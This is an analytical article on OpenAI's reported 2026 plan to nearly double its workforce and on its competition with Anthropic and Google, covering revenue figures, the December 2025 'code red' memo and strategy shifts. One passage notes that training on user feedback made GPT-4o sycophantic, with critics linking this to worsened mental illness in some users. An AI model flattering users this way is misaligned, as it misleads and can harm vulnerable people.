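# OpenAI's 2026 hiring plan and its competition with Anthropic

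## The March 2026 report and the two companies

On 21 March 2026 the Financial Times (FT) reported that OpenAI, the San Francisco company that makes the chatbot ChatGPT, planned to grow from about 4,500 employees to about 8,000 by the end of the year. Many outlets then described the hiring as an attempt to win customers back from Anthropic, a younger company whose AI model, Claude, was selling fast to businesses. OpenAI had not announced the plan and did not publicly give this explanation for it.

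### What the FT reported

The FT cited two unnamed people with direct knowledge of the plan. Bloomberg's account of the story, *OpenAI plans to almost double its headcount this year, FT says* (Tetley, 2026), reported that most of the new staff would work in product development, engineering, research and sales. OpenAI had also taken more office space in San Francisco, bringing its total there to over one million square feet. TechSpot's longer account of the FT article gave an average pace of a dozen new hires a day and described a role called "technical ambassadorship", for specialists who help businesses use OpenAI's tools.

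None of the staffing figures came from OpenAI on the record. Reuters could not immediately verify them and got no immediate reply from the company, according to the Reuters text in Republic World's *OpenAI to Nearly Double Workforce To 8,000 By End-2026* (2026). Bloomberg got no immediate reply either, and TechSpot labelled its version "Rumor mill". An OpenAI spokesperson did speak to the FT, but in the remarks included in PYMNTS's *OpenAI Beefs Up Staff to Take on Claude*, the spokesperson attacked the use of card data from the payments company Ramp to measure market share. As far as the retellings show, OpenAI did not use that chance to dispute the headcount figures. This is slight evidence that the figures are right, though companies often stay quiet about staffing plans whether or not press reports are accurate.

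OpenAI does not appear to have confirmed the target since. Ten days after the FT's story, OpenAI (2026) announced the close of a funding round and published figures for revenue, users and subscribers, but not for staff. A stock market prospectus would normally include a headcount, but OpenAI's June filing for a listing was confidential, according to CBS News' *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO*, so the public cannot look the number up.

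The starting figure of 4,500 has slightly better support than the target. *OpenAI* (Palazzolo, Muppidi and Gardizy, 2026), an organisation chart that the technology news site The Information updates, also listed roughly 4,500 employees on 26 March, but that was five days after the FT's story and the chart may repeat the FT's figure. The July version (Palazzolo, 2026) still listed roughly 4,500. Either OpenAI had barely grown in four months or The Information hadn't updated the number, and the second seems at least as likely.

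The lease is a different kind of evidence because it commits the company to spending money. If all employees worked in San Francisco, which they don't, a million square feet would provide about 220 square feet each for 4,500 people or 125 each for 8,000. That much space is consistent with a company expecting to get much bigger, but it doesn't show whether the company was planning for 6,000 employees or 8,000.

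### The pace of hiring

The plan adds 3,500 people, an increase of 78%. Spread over the 285 days left in 2026 after 21 March, that is 12.3 people a day. This matches the FT's figure of a dozen a day, so the FT probably calculated the pace from the two headcounts rather than getting it from its sources. Counting only the 204 weekdays left in the year, the pace is about 17 a day, or nearly 18 excluding US public holidays.

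These figures are for net hiring, meaning the people who join minus the people who leave. OpenAI had to hire more people than these figures show to reach its headcount target, because it also had to replace those who left. If, for illustration, staff left at a rate of 10% a year, about 490 people would leave over the period, based on an average workforce of about 6,250. OpenAI would then need to hire almost 4,000 people to end the year at 8,000, which is 14 per calendar day or between 19 and 20 per weekday.

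Some of those joiners could come from companies OpenAI acquires. Tetley notes that in the weeks before the FT's story, OpenAI agreed to buy Promptfoo, which makes tools for testing the security of AI systems, and announced plans to buy Astral, which makes tools for Python programmers.

Hiring twelve people a day for a year would add about 4,500 and double the company. That is hard to reconcile with what Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told a public audience in January. IT Brief UK quotes him as planning to "dramatically slow down how quickly we grow" because AI tools would let fewer people do more. Tangermann, in *Sam Altman Says OpenAI Is Slashing Its Hiring Pace*, reported the same remarks and attributed them to financial pressure. The January statement and the March plan are compatible if OpenAI had been growing even faster in 2025, or if it changed its mind in between. But the apparent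 conflict is a reason for some doubt about the 8,000 figure, and any account of why OpenAI wanted so many people has to explain the January statement.

### OpenAI and Anthropic in March 2026

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit research laboratory and became a mass-market business after it released ChatGPT in late 2022. OpenAI reported that by the end of March 2026, ChatGPT had more than 900 million weekly users and over 50 million subscribers. The company also sold Codex, a coding agent (software that writes and edits code with little supervision), which had more than 2 million weekly users. It charged developers to build its models into their software and had just begun to earn money from an advertising trial.

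Business customers, also called enterprise customers, are organisations that pay for AI for their staff or their products. Someone who pays for ChatGPT with their own money is an individual user, even if they mostly use it at work. OpenAI said that enterprise customers brought in a little over 40% of its revenue and expected their share to equal the consumer share by the end of 2026. With total revenue of $2 billion a month and a 40:60 split, business revenue would have to grow by half, from $800 million to $1.2 billion a month, even if consumer revenue stayed flat. OpenAI therefore had a large sales goal to meet whatever Anthropic did.

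Press stories that month put OpenAI's valuation at either $730 billion or $840 billion, and both figures are correct. OpenAI's *Scaling AI for everyone* (2026) announced $110 billion of new investment on 27 February at a "pre-money" valuation of $730 billion, which excludes the new investment. Including it gives $840 billion. The round had reached $122 billion when it closed on 31 March, bringing the valuation to $852 billion.

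A group that had left OpenAI founded Anthropic in 2021 as a public benefit corporation. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document a US company files before selling shares to the public, explains that this status requires the company to balance its shareholders' financial interests against both the interests of people its conduct affects and its stated purpose of developing advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. Anthropic offers Claude as a chatbot and as a model that other companies build on. Its best-known product for programmers is Claude Code, a coding agent that competes directly with OpenAI's Codex.

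The two companies had different sources of revenue. About 85% of Anthropic's came from business customers, according to InterCapital, an investment firm. In February 2026 Anthropic raised $30 billion at a valuation of $380 billion, less than half of OpenAI's. It said at the time that more than 500 customers were each spending over $1 million a year, up from a dozen two years earlier. *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (Nolan, 2026) reports that, according to the company's filing, its top five customers supplied about a quarter of revenue in the first nine months of 2026, and nearly half of revenue passed through cloud marketplaces run by Amazon, Google and Microsoft.

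Most of the available comparisons use annualised revenue, or "run rate", which is usually the latest month's revenue multiplied by twelve (Willison, 2026). For a fast-growing company, this is far higher than its revenue over the past twelve months, and one unusually good month can inflate it. Still, the figures give a rough picture of the first months of 2026. The OpenAI figures come from RTÉ's *OpenAI tops $25 billion in annualised revenue*, which repeats reporting by The Information, and from OpenAI's own monthly figure. The Anthropic figures come from the company, from PYMNTS's *Enterprises Drive Anthropic Run-Rate Revenue to $19 Billion* and from Axios' *Anthropic's unprecedented growth* (2026).

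| | OpenAI, annualised | Anthropic, annualised |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2025 | $21.4 billion (RTÉ) | $9 billion (Axios) |
| February 2026 | $25 billion at month's end (RTÉ) | $14 billion (Anthropic) |
| March 2026 | about $24 billion, from $2 billion a month (OpenAI) | over $19 billion at the start of the month (PYMNTS) |
| Early April 2026 | no figure | over $30 billion (Axios) |

OpenAI's apparent dip in March is almost certainly due to rounding. According to TechSpot's retelling, Anthropic had been adding around $1 billion of annualised revenue a week since January. The figures in Anthropic's column fit that claim, with a gain of about $10 billion in the nine weeks to 3 March. Anthropic then gained another $11 billion in roughly five weeks, so the FT's story appeared just as it was overtaking OpenAI in annualised revenue.

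Anthropic was probably already ahead among business customers. Forty per cent of OpenAI's $24 billion is a little under $10 billion, while 85% of Anthropic's $19 billion is about $16 billion. The exact gap is uncertain, because the 85% comes from a page written some months later and the two companies may separate business from individual customers differently. But the shares would have to be badly wrong for OpenAI to have been ahead.

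Anthropic was the smaller employer but was growing faster. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reached 5,300 Employees as Revenue per Employee Topped $6.6 Million* (2026) reports that, according to the company's filing, Anthropic had about 940 staff at the end of 2024 and about 5,300 on 30 September 2026. It had about 3,200 at the end of March 2026 if it grew by the same percentage each month, or about 4,100 if it added the same number of people each month. Its workforce grew more than fivefold over the full 21 months, which makes a 78% increase at OpenAI look less unusual than it would in most industries.

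### How the press named the rival

The coverage all goes back to one FT article, but outlets disagreed about whom OpenAI was hiring to compete with. Ben's Bites' *Sources*, a news aggregator's entry, preserves the article's opening, in which OpenAI "accelerates a push to sell to businesses", and its summary adds the aim of stopping Anthropic's momentum with those customers. TechSpot gave the same motive, and PYMNTS put Claude in its headline. Semafor's *OpenAI to nearly double headcount this year* (2026) explained as background that OpenAI had been losing business customers to Anthropic while its chatbot stayed popular with individuals. Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly plans to double its workforce to 8,000 employees* also named Anthropic but described the motive as "likely". The Decoder's *OpenAI plans to nearly double its workforce by 2026* narrowed the competition to coding.

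Bloomberg named Anthropic and Google together in its first sentence, and later paired Anthropic with Microsoft when discussing competition for corporate customers who use AI to write code. Business Chief's *Inside OpenAI's Plans to Keep Pace with Competitors* described Google as gaining everyday chatbot users and Anthropic as gaining business customers.

Republic World's summary named only Google's Gemini as a rival. The Reuters text beneath it offers little support for that choice until the last paragraph, which recalls the "code red" of December 2025, when Altman told staff to prioritize improving ChatGPT over other projects after Google released Gemini 3. But the same text also describes specialists whose job is to help businesses. Another article on the site, *OpenAI Plans to Double Workforce to 8,000 by 2026*, singled out no rival in its headline or summary and presented the hiring as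 general expansion, paid for by one of the industry's largest funding rounds.

More outlets named Anthropic than Google as the rival behind the plan, but they were all rewriting the same FT article, so their agreement adds no evidence. The retellings attribute the numbers and the departments to the two unnamed sources, while the motive seems to be context that the FT supplied. The only person close to OpenAI whom TechSpot's version cites on strategy, an unnamed investor, worried about both rivals and feared a "no man's land" between Google's reach among consumers and Anthropic's hold on businesses.

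The coverage leaves three explanations of the plan:

- OpenAI was hiring mainly to win business customers back from Anthropic.
- Google and the contest for ordinary ChatGPT users mattered as much as Anthropic did.
- OpenAI was growing quickly and had the money, and would have hired on about this scale whatever its rivals were doing.

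## The case that the hiring was an answer to Anthropic

The argument starts with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. It got the company into large businesses, and its revenue then grew so fast that OpenAI's leaders dropped other projects to compete for the same customers. They expected businesses to supply half of OpenAI's revenue by the end of 2026. Selling to businesses and fitting software to their needs takes a lot of people, so OpenAI set out to hire them. The evidence for most of this is good, but the evidence that the new strategy led to the headcount target is weaker.

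### How a coding tool led to wider sales

Claude Code is an agent that takes a programming task, such as fixing a bug, then reads the code, edits the files, runs tests and returns the changes for review. Anthropic first released it in February 2025, two months before OpenAI released its first comparable Codex tool, according to *Anthropic*, a profile by the private-company research firm Sacra.

A company can start with a few subscriptions for its programmers, but Anthropic charges for use beyond the subscription's allowance. The agent calls the model many times during a single task, so the bill grows as programmers give it more and longer tasks, even if nobody else signs up. Sacra reports that usage-based charges brought in 79% of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026, and subscriptions 21%.

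Anthropic's work on coding also helped it sell to other departments. An agent that can open files, use other programs and work through a long task can also review a contract or update a financial model, and Anthropic sold such an agent to office workers as Claude Cowork. The popularity of Cowork and Anthropic's coding product set off a stock market sell-off in early February, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Shelving Side Projects to Focus on Key Business*. Business technology companies lost more than $800 billion in market value as analysts pointed to tools that could automate contract reviews and legal briefings. Share prices are weak evidence of what companies were buying, but the sell-off shows that investors expected the tools to spread beyond programming.

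The best figures on Claude Code's sales come from Anthropic's funding announcement of 12 February 2026. Claude Code's annualised revenue had passed $2.5 billion, more than double its level at the start of the year. Over half of that revenue came from businesses, whose subscriptions had quadrupled in six weeks. Anthropic's total annualised revenue rose by about $5 billion over the same six weeks, so Claude Code accounted for between a quarter and a half of the growth. Coding's full contribution was probably larger, because other companies' coding products also run on Claude.

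Anthropic's investors credit coding too. GIC, the Singaporean state fund that co-led the February round, described businesses that start with a single use of Claude, such as Claude Code, and then expand. In ITPro's *Anthropic says $30bn funding round will help ‘fuel’ frontier AI research*, Philippe Laffont of the investment firm Coatue said that the focus on coding agents had sped up Anthropic's progress towards large-scale adoption. Both firms have a financial interest in that account. Denise Dresser, OpenAI's chief revenue officer, had reason to play Anthropic down, so Dresser's view is stronger evidence. In an April note to staff, Dresser conceded that coding had given Anthropic "an early wedge" in the race for enterprise customers. The note appears in *OpenAI investors question $852bn valuation as strategy shifts* (2026), an FT article reprinted by The Irish Times.

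Coding probably wasn't Anthropic's only attraction. Fortune (2025) credited its emphasis on safety with winning over big companies. In early December 2025, the magazine already described Anthropic as the supplier that large businesses seemed to prefer, so OpenAI's problem was at least three months old when the FT reported the hiring plan.

### Anthropic's growth up to March 2026

TechSpot's figure of around $1 billion of new annualised revenue a week is right as an average, since the gain over the nine weeks to 3 March was $1.1 billion a week. But growth sped up during that period. Anthropic's own statements, which Willison collected, imply a pace of roughly $0.8 billion a week up to 12 February. The March total, which Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* also gives, implies about $1.8 billion a week after that. All these numbers are rounded and the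 later stretch is under three weeks long, so the $1.8 billion could easily be off by a few hundred million.

Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $1 billion to $9 billion in 2025, according to You and Bye (2026) in *An update on AI’s most important number*, a newsletter article from the research group Epoch AI. That is an average increase of about $150 million a week. In the first nine weeks of 2026, it grew seven times as fast in dollar terms.

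Annualised figures can overstate a company's revenue, but Anthropic's were, if anything, too low. If the annualised figure rose in a straight line between each reported date, reaching the $30 billion that The Irish Times gives for the end of March, revenue for the first quarter would have been about $4.1 billion. The actual figure, which Anthropic has since published in its share-sale filing, was $4.73 billion, according to Sacra. That is more than the company's revenue for all of 2025.

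Anthropic's revenue figures may still make it look too big next to OpenAI. When customers buy Claude through Amazon or Google, Anthropic counts the whole sale as revenue, including the cloud company's share. Dresser told staff that this overstated Anthropic's figure by roughly $8 billion. A person close to Anthropic replied, in the same Irish Times article, that the method is correct because Anthropic is the seller and the cloud companies are only its distributors. Subtracting the $8 billion would leave $22 billion at the end of March, below the $25 billion OpenAI had reached in February. So it's unclear whether Anthropic had overtaken OpenAI by then.

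This hardly affects the question of motive. If the same accounting had inflated all of Anthropic's figures by the same proportion, Anthropic would still have gained an average of about $0.8 billion a week up to 3 March. Even on Dresser's numbers, Anthropic was less than half OpenAI's size at New Year and had almost caught up by the end of March.

### OpenAI's change of priorities

On 16 March, five days before the FT's story, the Wall Street Journal reported that Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's products as its CEO of applications, had previewed a change of strategy at a company-wide meeting. Simo warned staff that OpenAI could lose its chance if it let "side quests" distract it, according to PYMNTS, which quoted the Journal. Simo said OpenAI had to get productivity right, particularly "on the business front". Simo also called Anthropic's success a "wake-up call" and told staff that OpenAI had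 to regain its lead among software developers and enterprise customers.

Simo also compared the situation to the "code red" Altman had declared in December, saying, "We are very much acting as if it's a code red." But Simo did not declare a new one, and said that declaring codes for everything didn't make much sense. (The Decoder's *OpenAI plans to merge ChatGPT, Codex, and Atlas browser* (2026) omits "I don't think" from this second remark, which reverses its meaning.) According to *OpenAI to cut back on side projects to focus on core business* (Arámburo, 2026), a Reuters summary of the Journal's report, Altman and Mark Chen, the chief research officer, were reviewing which areas to cut back and expected to tell staff in the following weeks. OpenAI declined to comment to Reuters.

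Simo seems to have meant "side quests" to cover the kinds of products that OpenAI had launched or announced in 2025, such as the video generator Sora, the web browser Atlas, a hardware device developed with the designer Jony Ive and shopping features inside ChatGPT. Altman had compared OpenAI's approach to betting on a series of startups.

The strongest evidence for this reading is that Simo, an executive, named Anthropic to the staff as a reason to change course. A source with knowledge of the matter told the FT much the same. Futurism quotes this person as saying that OpenAI "kind of rotated on its axis" after the unexpected success of coding models like Anthropic's.

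OpenAI acted on the new priorities within days. By 20 March the Journal had reported a plan to combine ChatGPT, Codex and Atlas in a single desktop "superapp". Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, was temporarily leading the overhaul, and Simo would handle the app's distribution. The app would emphasise agents that carry out tasks on the user's computer. OpenAI saw it partly as a way to compete with Anthropic, which already offered its chatbot, Claude Code and Cowork in one desktop app. In an internal memo, Simo wrote that spreading work across too many apps had slowed the company down.

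OpenAI also shut Sora later in March, which ended Disney's plan to invest $1 billion. It shelved an "adult" chatbot too. Heath (2026), a technology journalist who was interviewing the Codex team when the Sora news broke, put Codex at the centre of the shift. He wrote that OpenAI was moving resources out of side bets because it had realised that coding agents were useful for much more than coding. Anthropic had already expanded from programmers to other office workers in the same way. But OpenAI's new discipline had limits, since it spent hundreds of millions of dollars on TBPN, a technology talk show, two weeks after Simo's warning, according to The Irish Times.

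The two acquisitions that month fit the pattern only loosely. Astral's users are programmers, whom Codex and Claude Code compete for. Promptfoo's security tests matter more to corporate buyers than to people using a chatbot at home. But Tetley notes that OpenAI had already bought small software startups in 2025, including Software Applications and Neptune.

OpenAI also had its own reasons to cut back, and some of the cuts would have made sense even if Anthropic had never existed. Current and former employees told the Journal that the company lacked focus and that its strategy was sometimes hard to follow. According to The Decoder's summary, managers often moved computing power between teams at short notice, and use of the Sora app went flat soon after it topped Apple's download chart. Simo explained publicly on X that companies should double down on new bets that start to work, "like we're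 seeing now with Codex". Executives naturally talk up their own products in public and a rival's success in private, and both accounts may be true.

OpenAI may have seen an opportunity as well as a threat. The Pentagon had recently designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and Anthropic was suing the government over the decision. PYMNTS reports that the designation made some businesses hesitant to work with Anthropic. If OpenAI wanted to win over those businesses, it would have had a good reason to add sales staff quickly.

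### Half of revenue from businesses

To raise the business share of revenue from about 40% to half by year-end, OpenAI has to grow business revenue faster than consumer revenue, which is also growing. If consumer revenue grew by half over the rest of the year, business revenue would have to more than double to match it.

Expecting that much growth gave OpenAI a clear reason to hire salespeople and engineers who work with customers. It is less clear that the hiring was an answer to Anthropic. A person who had worked on OpenAI's computing supply told the FT that business sales have much higher margins than consumer sales, and that moving computing power from one to the other is trivial. OpenAI was losing billions of dollars a year and preparing to go public, so it would have wanted more business revenue even without a strong rival.

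Some of OpenAI's investors were worried about its position between Google and Anthropic. In April, an investor who had backed both OpenAI and Anthropic repeated the March warning of a "no man's land". The investor said OpenAI's latest price only made sense if the company went public at $1.2 trillion or more, while Anthropic's shares were available at a valuation of $380 billion.

This fear is a reason to push into the business market, but it concerns Google as much as Anthropic. Other investors wanted the opposite. An early backer of OpenAI asked why a company with a billion users and fast growth was "talking about enterprise and code." Sarah Friar, the chief financial officer, rejected the suggestion that investors didn't support the strategy and pointed to the $122 billion they had just invested.

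### Did Anthropic cause the headcount target?

This shows that OpenAI had a motive and that the timing fits. It doesn't show that OpenAI set the target of 8,000 because of Anthropic, and nobody quoted in the coverage says so. Simo was talking about products and priorities, and the FT source who used the phrase "rotated on its axis" was describing the company's direction. The two sources for the hiring plan gave the numbers and the departments.

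The link between the hiring and Anthropic comes from reporters. Most of them made it with the word "as", which puts two events side by side and leaves readers to assume that one led to the other. PYMNTS reported that OpenAI is hiring as it steps up its focus on business customers and takes on Anthropic. Telecom Live's *OpenAI to hire in thousands as the company takes on Anthropic* goes a little further and calls the recruitment central to a new strategy, but it also names both rivals.

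DigitalToday, a South Korean outlet, wrote that the hiring plan "aims to break through" a situation in which Anthropic was pushing OpenAI back among corporate customers. It cited the FT and the FT's two sources. This is the clearest causal statement in the coverage, but it is a paraphrase, and the FT's opening sentence, as Ben's Bites preserved it, makes a weaker claim. New Kerala's *OpenAI Plans to Double Workforce to 8,000 Amid AI Market Battle*, which carries an Indian news agency's summary, uses "in response" to describe OpenAI's renewed focus on ChatGPT and Codex rather than the hiring plan.

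The FT's own article from April is more telling, since the paper had had three weeks to develop the story. It stated in its own voice that Anthropic's success had "precipitated a strategic rethink". The hiring plan appears much later, after a list of projects that OpenAI had dropped or scaled back. It is introduced with the words "Expansion continues in other areas" and followed by a new London office and OpenAI's computing deals. The sentence on hiring also mentions the expected rise in business revenue, so the FT saw some connection between hiring and business sales. But if its reporters had known that Anthropic was the reason for the hiring plan, they would probably have said so in this article. Evans (2026), a technology analyst's newsletter from the day after the FT's first story, also linked Anthropic's coding tools to the end of the side quests and reported the hiring as a separate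 item.

On its own, the new focus might have led OpenAI to hire fewer people, because dropping projects frees staff as well as computing power. The argument explains a near doubling of staff only if business customers take far more staff time than consumers do. The Decoder suggested something like this when it guessed that much of the hiring was for Frontier, OpenAI's platform for running agents inside companies, which needs developers on site. That guess is plausible, but it would mean that the immediate reason for the hiring was the work of installing Frontier.

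The dates also give reason for doubt, because the hiring plan was probably older than the all-hands meeting. OpenAI had already leased the extra office space when the FT's story appeared, only days after the Journal reported on the meeting. Companies rarely plan for 3,500 extra people and find room for them within days. The plan could still have been a reaction to Anthropic, whose growth had been visible since January.

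The strongest evidence for this reading may be the timing, which press coverage mostly missed. In January Altman was promising to slow hiring dramatically, but by March OpenAI reportedly planned to grow its workforce by 78%. If OpenAI changed its mind, Anthropic's growth may be the reason, since its annualised revenue roughly doubled between New Year and early March. But OpenAI also announced $110 billion of new investment on 27 February, which would have made the same hiring affordable whatever Anthropic was doing. A headcount target from before January would help separate the two explanations, but OpenAI doesn't appear to have published one.

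## The December 2025 "code red" memo and the case that Google mattered as much

Altman's "code red" memo of 1 December 2025 put ChatGPT ahead of OpenAI's other projects. It was mainly a response to Google, which had released a strong new model, Gemini 3, two weeks earlier. If the hiring plan grew out of that memo, OpenAI was hiring to compete with Google as well as Anthropic. There is good evidence of what Altman asked for in December, but much less evidence connecting his request to the plan to add 3,500 people.

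### What Altman told staff

The Information and the Wall Street Journal reported the memo on 2 December, and Bloomberg had its own source. The coverage quotes only a few of Altman's words. The best-known line, "We are at a critical time for ChatGPT", appears in SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman reportedly declares ‘code red’* (2025). According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Urges ‘Code Red’ ChatGPT Push as Rivals Move In* (2025), Altman also called for a "surge". A week later the Journal published two more phrases. *Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google* (Schechner, Jin and Hagey, 2025) quotes the memo's instruction to make "better use of user signals". Tangermann's *Details Emerge on Sam Altman’s Panic Sweats* repeats the other phrase, that OpenAI "should be at the top of things like LM Arena". LM Arena is a public leaderboard where users compare two models'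 answers to the same prompt and vote for the better one.

The rest is paraphrase. Altman wanted ChatGPT to be faster, more reliable, better at adapting to each user and able to answer a wider range of questions. eWeek's *OpenAI Hits the Panic Button as Sam Altman Declares ‘Code Red’* (2025) quotes some of this as Altman's own words, but the same phrases appear in the Journal's own summary, which Thurrott's *OpenAI Declares ‘Code Red’ Alert* reproduces word for word. MacRumors' *Sam Altman Declares 'Code Red' for ChatGPT, Delays OpenAI Advertising Plans* (2025) adds image generation to the list.

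The phrase about user signals is the clearest sign that Altman was thinking of consumers more than corporate customers. User signals are data such as one-click feedback from ordinary users, as opposed to ratings by professionals. Training on that feedback had helped make an earlier model, GPT-4o, sycophantic, and critics have accused the model of worsening some users' mental illness. But the training had also produced a large rise in the number of people using ChatGPT each day, according to Schechner and colleagues. Altman thought OpenAI could now get the extra use without the worst of the harm.

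To free people for this work, Altman postponed advertising, AI agents for shopping and health, and a personal assistant called Pulse. Sora was to pause for eight weeks. SiliconANGLE notes that Altman did not scrap these projects. The people responsible for improving the chatbot would have a daily call, and Altman encouraged temporary transfers between teams, according to a Verge report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI Declares 'Code Red' As Google Catches Up In AI Race*. These steps all redeployed existing OpenAI employees.

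Accounts differ on how many resources the rest of the company lost. Simo said on a podcast that the code red mainly affected ChatGPT and product research teams while long-term research continued, according to The Mainstream's *OpenAI ends ‘code red’ focus on ChatGPT*. The American Bazaar reported that OpenAI had been moving staff and computing power from experimental projects to ChatGPT, and that this led to several prominent departures. Jerry Tworek, a vice president of research, left in January after OpenAI repeatedly refused requests for more resources. Both accounts could be true if the long-term groups kept working with less computing power than they wanted.

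### Why Gemini 3 worried OpenAI

Google released Gemini 3 on 18 November. It set a record on MathArena Apex, a test of especially hard questions from recent mathematics contests, and beat rival models on several programming tests. Goldman (2025) reported in *Sam Altman declares ‘Code Red’ as Google’s Gemini surges* that Google also put the model into its search engine and other products on the day of its release.

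OpenAI was used to being first on LM Arena, and the scores show the lost lead that Altman was complaining about. *Sam Altman's Code Red*, a thread on an investors' forum, preserves the scores. It is a weak source, though the poster linked to archived copies. In August, OpenAI's GPT-5 was first with 1,463 points. By November, Gemini 3 Pro led with 1,492, Claude Opus 4.5 had 1,466 and OpenAI's newer GPT-5.1 was fifth with 1,461. Under the usual interpretation of such scores, a 31-point lead means voters would prefer Gemini's answer to GPT-5.1's about 54% of the time, a difference most users would struggle to notice.

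In a November memo, before the code red, Altman warned staff of "temporary economic headwinds" and wrote, "I expect the vibes out there to be rough for a bit." *Inside OpenAI’s fragile lead in the AI race* (Kahn, Oreskovic and Clifford, 2025) places the remark about rough vibes in the code red memo, but Goldman and The Daily Upside's *Behind Sam Altman’s ‘Code Red’ Response to OpenAI Competitors’ Gains* attribute it to the November memo.

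Google's Gemini app was growing quickly too, from 450 million monthly users in July to 650 million in October, while ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users. The gap is wider than it looks, because someone who opens Gemini once a month counts towards Google's total but would be missing from most weekly counts.

Website traffic was less worrying for OpenAI. Kahn and colleagues cite preliminary data from the analytics firm SimilarWeb, in which visits to Gemini rose 14.3% in November to 1.35 billion, while visits to ChatGPT fell from about 6 billion to 5.84 billion, still more than four times Gemini's total. November is a day shorter than October, which is enough to explain ChatGPT's drop, so these figures don't show that Gemini was taking many visits away from it.

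OpenAI would have needed some of the improvements Altman wanted even without Gemini 3, because it also had problems of its own making. Users had complained that GPT-5, released in August, seemed cold, overly cautious and less helpful with simple tasks. OpenAI had already declared a "code orange", one step below red on its internal scale, over ChatGPT's quality, according to Search Engine Land's *OpenAI hits pause on ChatGPT ads as CEO declares a ‘code red’*.

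Anthropic received less attention in the same reports. It had released Claude Opus 4.5 the week before the memo and said the model beat Gemini 3 on several tests of coding and computer use. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI declares ‘Code Red’ as Google’s Gemini AI outpaces ChatGPT* called Google the biggest current threat and also mentioned that Claude was gaining business users. None of the phrases quoted from the memo concerns Anthropic or business customers, but Kahn and colleagues list Claude among the causes of OpenAI's earlier code reds.

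Google also threatened OpenAI's business revenue. A former OpenAI researcher told Kahn and colleagues that if Google's models pulled ahead, OpenAI would lose its API business, which sells developers access to its models. The researcher also thought Google might make Gemini entirely free, which could destroy ChatGPT's subscription sales. Google could afford this for much longer than OpenAI could. It also had nine products with over a billion users each, so it could offer Gemini to people there without persuading them to download anything.

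### From GPT-5.2 to the end of the code red

OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on 11 December, ten days after the memo. Simo told reporters that the code red had helped but was "not the reason it is coming out this week in particular". The company had been building the model for many months, and some customers had been testing it for several weeks, so Fortune (2025) concluded that the model was finished before Altman wrote the memo.

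GPT-5.2 was also an odd product for a campaign to please ordinary chatbot users. OpenAI promoted it with GDPval, its own test of professional tasks, on which GPT-5.2 equalled or beat human experts 70.9% of the time. Claude Opus 4.5 did so 59.6% of the time and Gemini 3 Pro 53.3%, so Anthropic was the closer rival on this test. The early testers that Fortune named were all companies, including the legal software firm Harvey and the file-storage company Box, which suggests that OpenAI was working hard on business uses before the code red.

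OpenAI followed with a new image generator on 16 December, aimed at the kind of user Google had won over with its own image tool, Nano Banana. Altman had already played down the threat from Google on the day GPT-5.2 came out, telling CNBC that "Gemini 3 has had less of an impact on our metrics than we feared," according to the Reuters report in The Standard's *OpenAI launches GPT-5.2 after code red push*. He had a strong incentive to say so in public, but the traffic figures are consistent with his claim.

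OpenAI's executives also presented the code red as routine. Mark Chen told Bloomberg that the company had declared several, each time to focus staff on "one particular topic" (*OpenAI Has Declared ‘Code Red’ Multiple Times, Executive Says*, 2025). Altman said they usually lasted six or eight weeks. OpenAI planned to end this one in late January with a second big product release. Advertising was back before then, and by 16 January The Information was running a newsletter about OpenAI's "ads push".

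The code red lasted much longer than planned. *OpenAI ends 'Code Red'; ChatGPT Adult Mode put on hold again* (Makwana, 2026) reported on 10 March, citing Heath, that it had ended after the release of GPT-5.4. Makwana and The Mainstream both give its length as nearly four months, but 1 December to 10 March is only 14 weeks. OpenAI released three models in that time.

The last of them, GPT-5.4, was even more clearly built for work than GPT-5.2. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.4* described improved spreadsheet and presentation skills and called the model the best available for developers building agents that complete real tasks across websites and software. Altman had delayed some agents at the start of this period, but GPT-5.4 was designed to run agents and was OpenAI's first general-purpose model with a built-in ability to operate a computer.

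### Google as a reason for the hiring

The FT's list of departments, which included research and product development as well as sales, gives some support to Bloomberg's account that the hiring was aimed at several rivals. A better model helps everyone who uses ChatGPT, at home or at work. If OpenAI had cared only about winning back companies, it could have put most of the new jobs into sales and customer support.

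That inference is shaky, because Codex also needs researchers and product engineers. The FT's list of departments, at least as Tetley reports it, has no numbers. It would fit a plan to put two-thirds of the new staff in sales as well as a very different plan in which two-thirds were researchers.

The argument is stronger in the consumer market. According to figures from the app-data firm Apptopia, cited in a Fudan University analysis, ChatGPT's share of the chatbot app market fell from 69.1% in January 2025 to 45.3% in January 2026, while Gemini's rose from 14.7% to 25.2%. Google was still a serious problem for OpenAI two months before the hiring story, even if Gemini 3 had done less damage than Altman feared. But Gemini gained 10.5 percentage points while ChatGPT lost 23.8, so other apps together gained more than Google did. ChatGPT was also adding users, because the market was still growing.

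It is less clear how 3,500 more employees would have solved OpenAI's problem with Google. Google's main advantage is that billions of people already use its products, and OpenAI can't overcome that by hiring. More researchers might produce a better model, and more product staff might give people reasons to stay with ChatGPT, but neither requires the technical ambassadors for business customers that the FT described. Google was probably one reason OpenAI wanted to grow, but that doesn't show it mattered as much as Anthropic.

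### One strategy or a change of direction?

The memo and the hiring plan appear to reflect different priorities. The memo temporarily moved existing staff to a product used mostly by individuals, while the March plan would permanently add staff at a time when executives were prioritizing business customers. CTech's *Code red* described the March strategy as a shift towards businesses "at the expense of the consumer market" and called it a response to Anthropic's success.

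Events in March support that reading. When the code red ended, The Mainstream expected OpenAI to return to a broader range of products and thought Sora might get new features within weeks. But within days, the press reported Simo's warning about "side quests". On 24 March OpenAI told employees that it was closing Sora, which Altman had paused for eight weeks in December, according to Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026). If OpenAI had been following a single plan since December, it would probably have closed Sora sooner, and it wouldn't have signed a deal ten days after the memo to put Disney characters in its products.

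Altman's January promise to slow hiring is a stronger objection to linking the memo with the March plan. The code red was still in force then, and he probably would not have made that promise if losing ground to Google had convinced him that OpenAI needed thousands more people.

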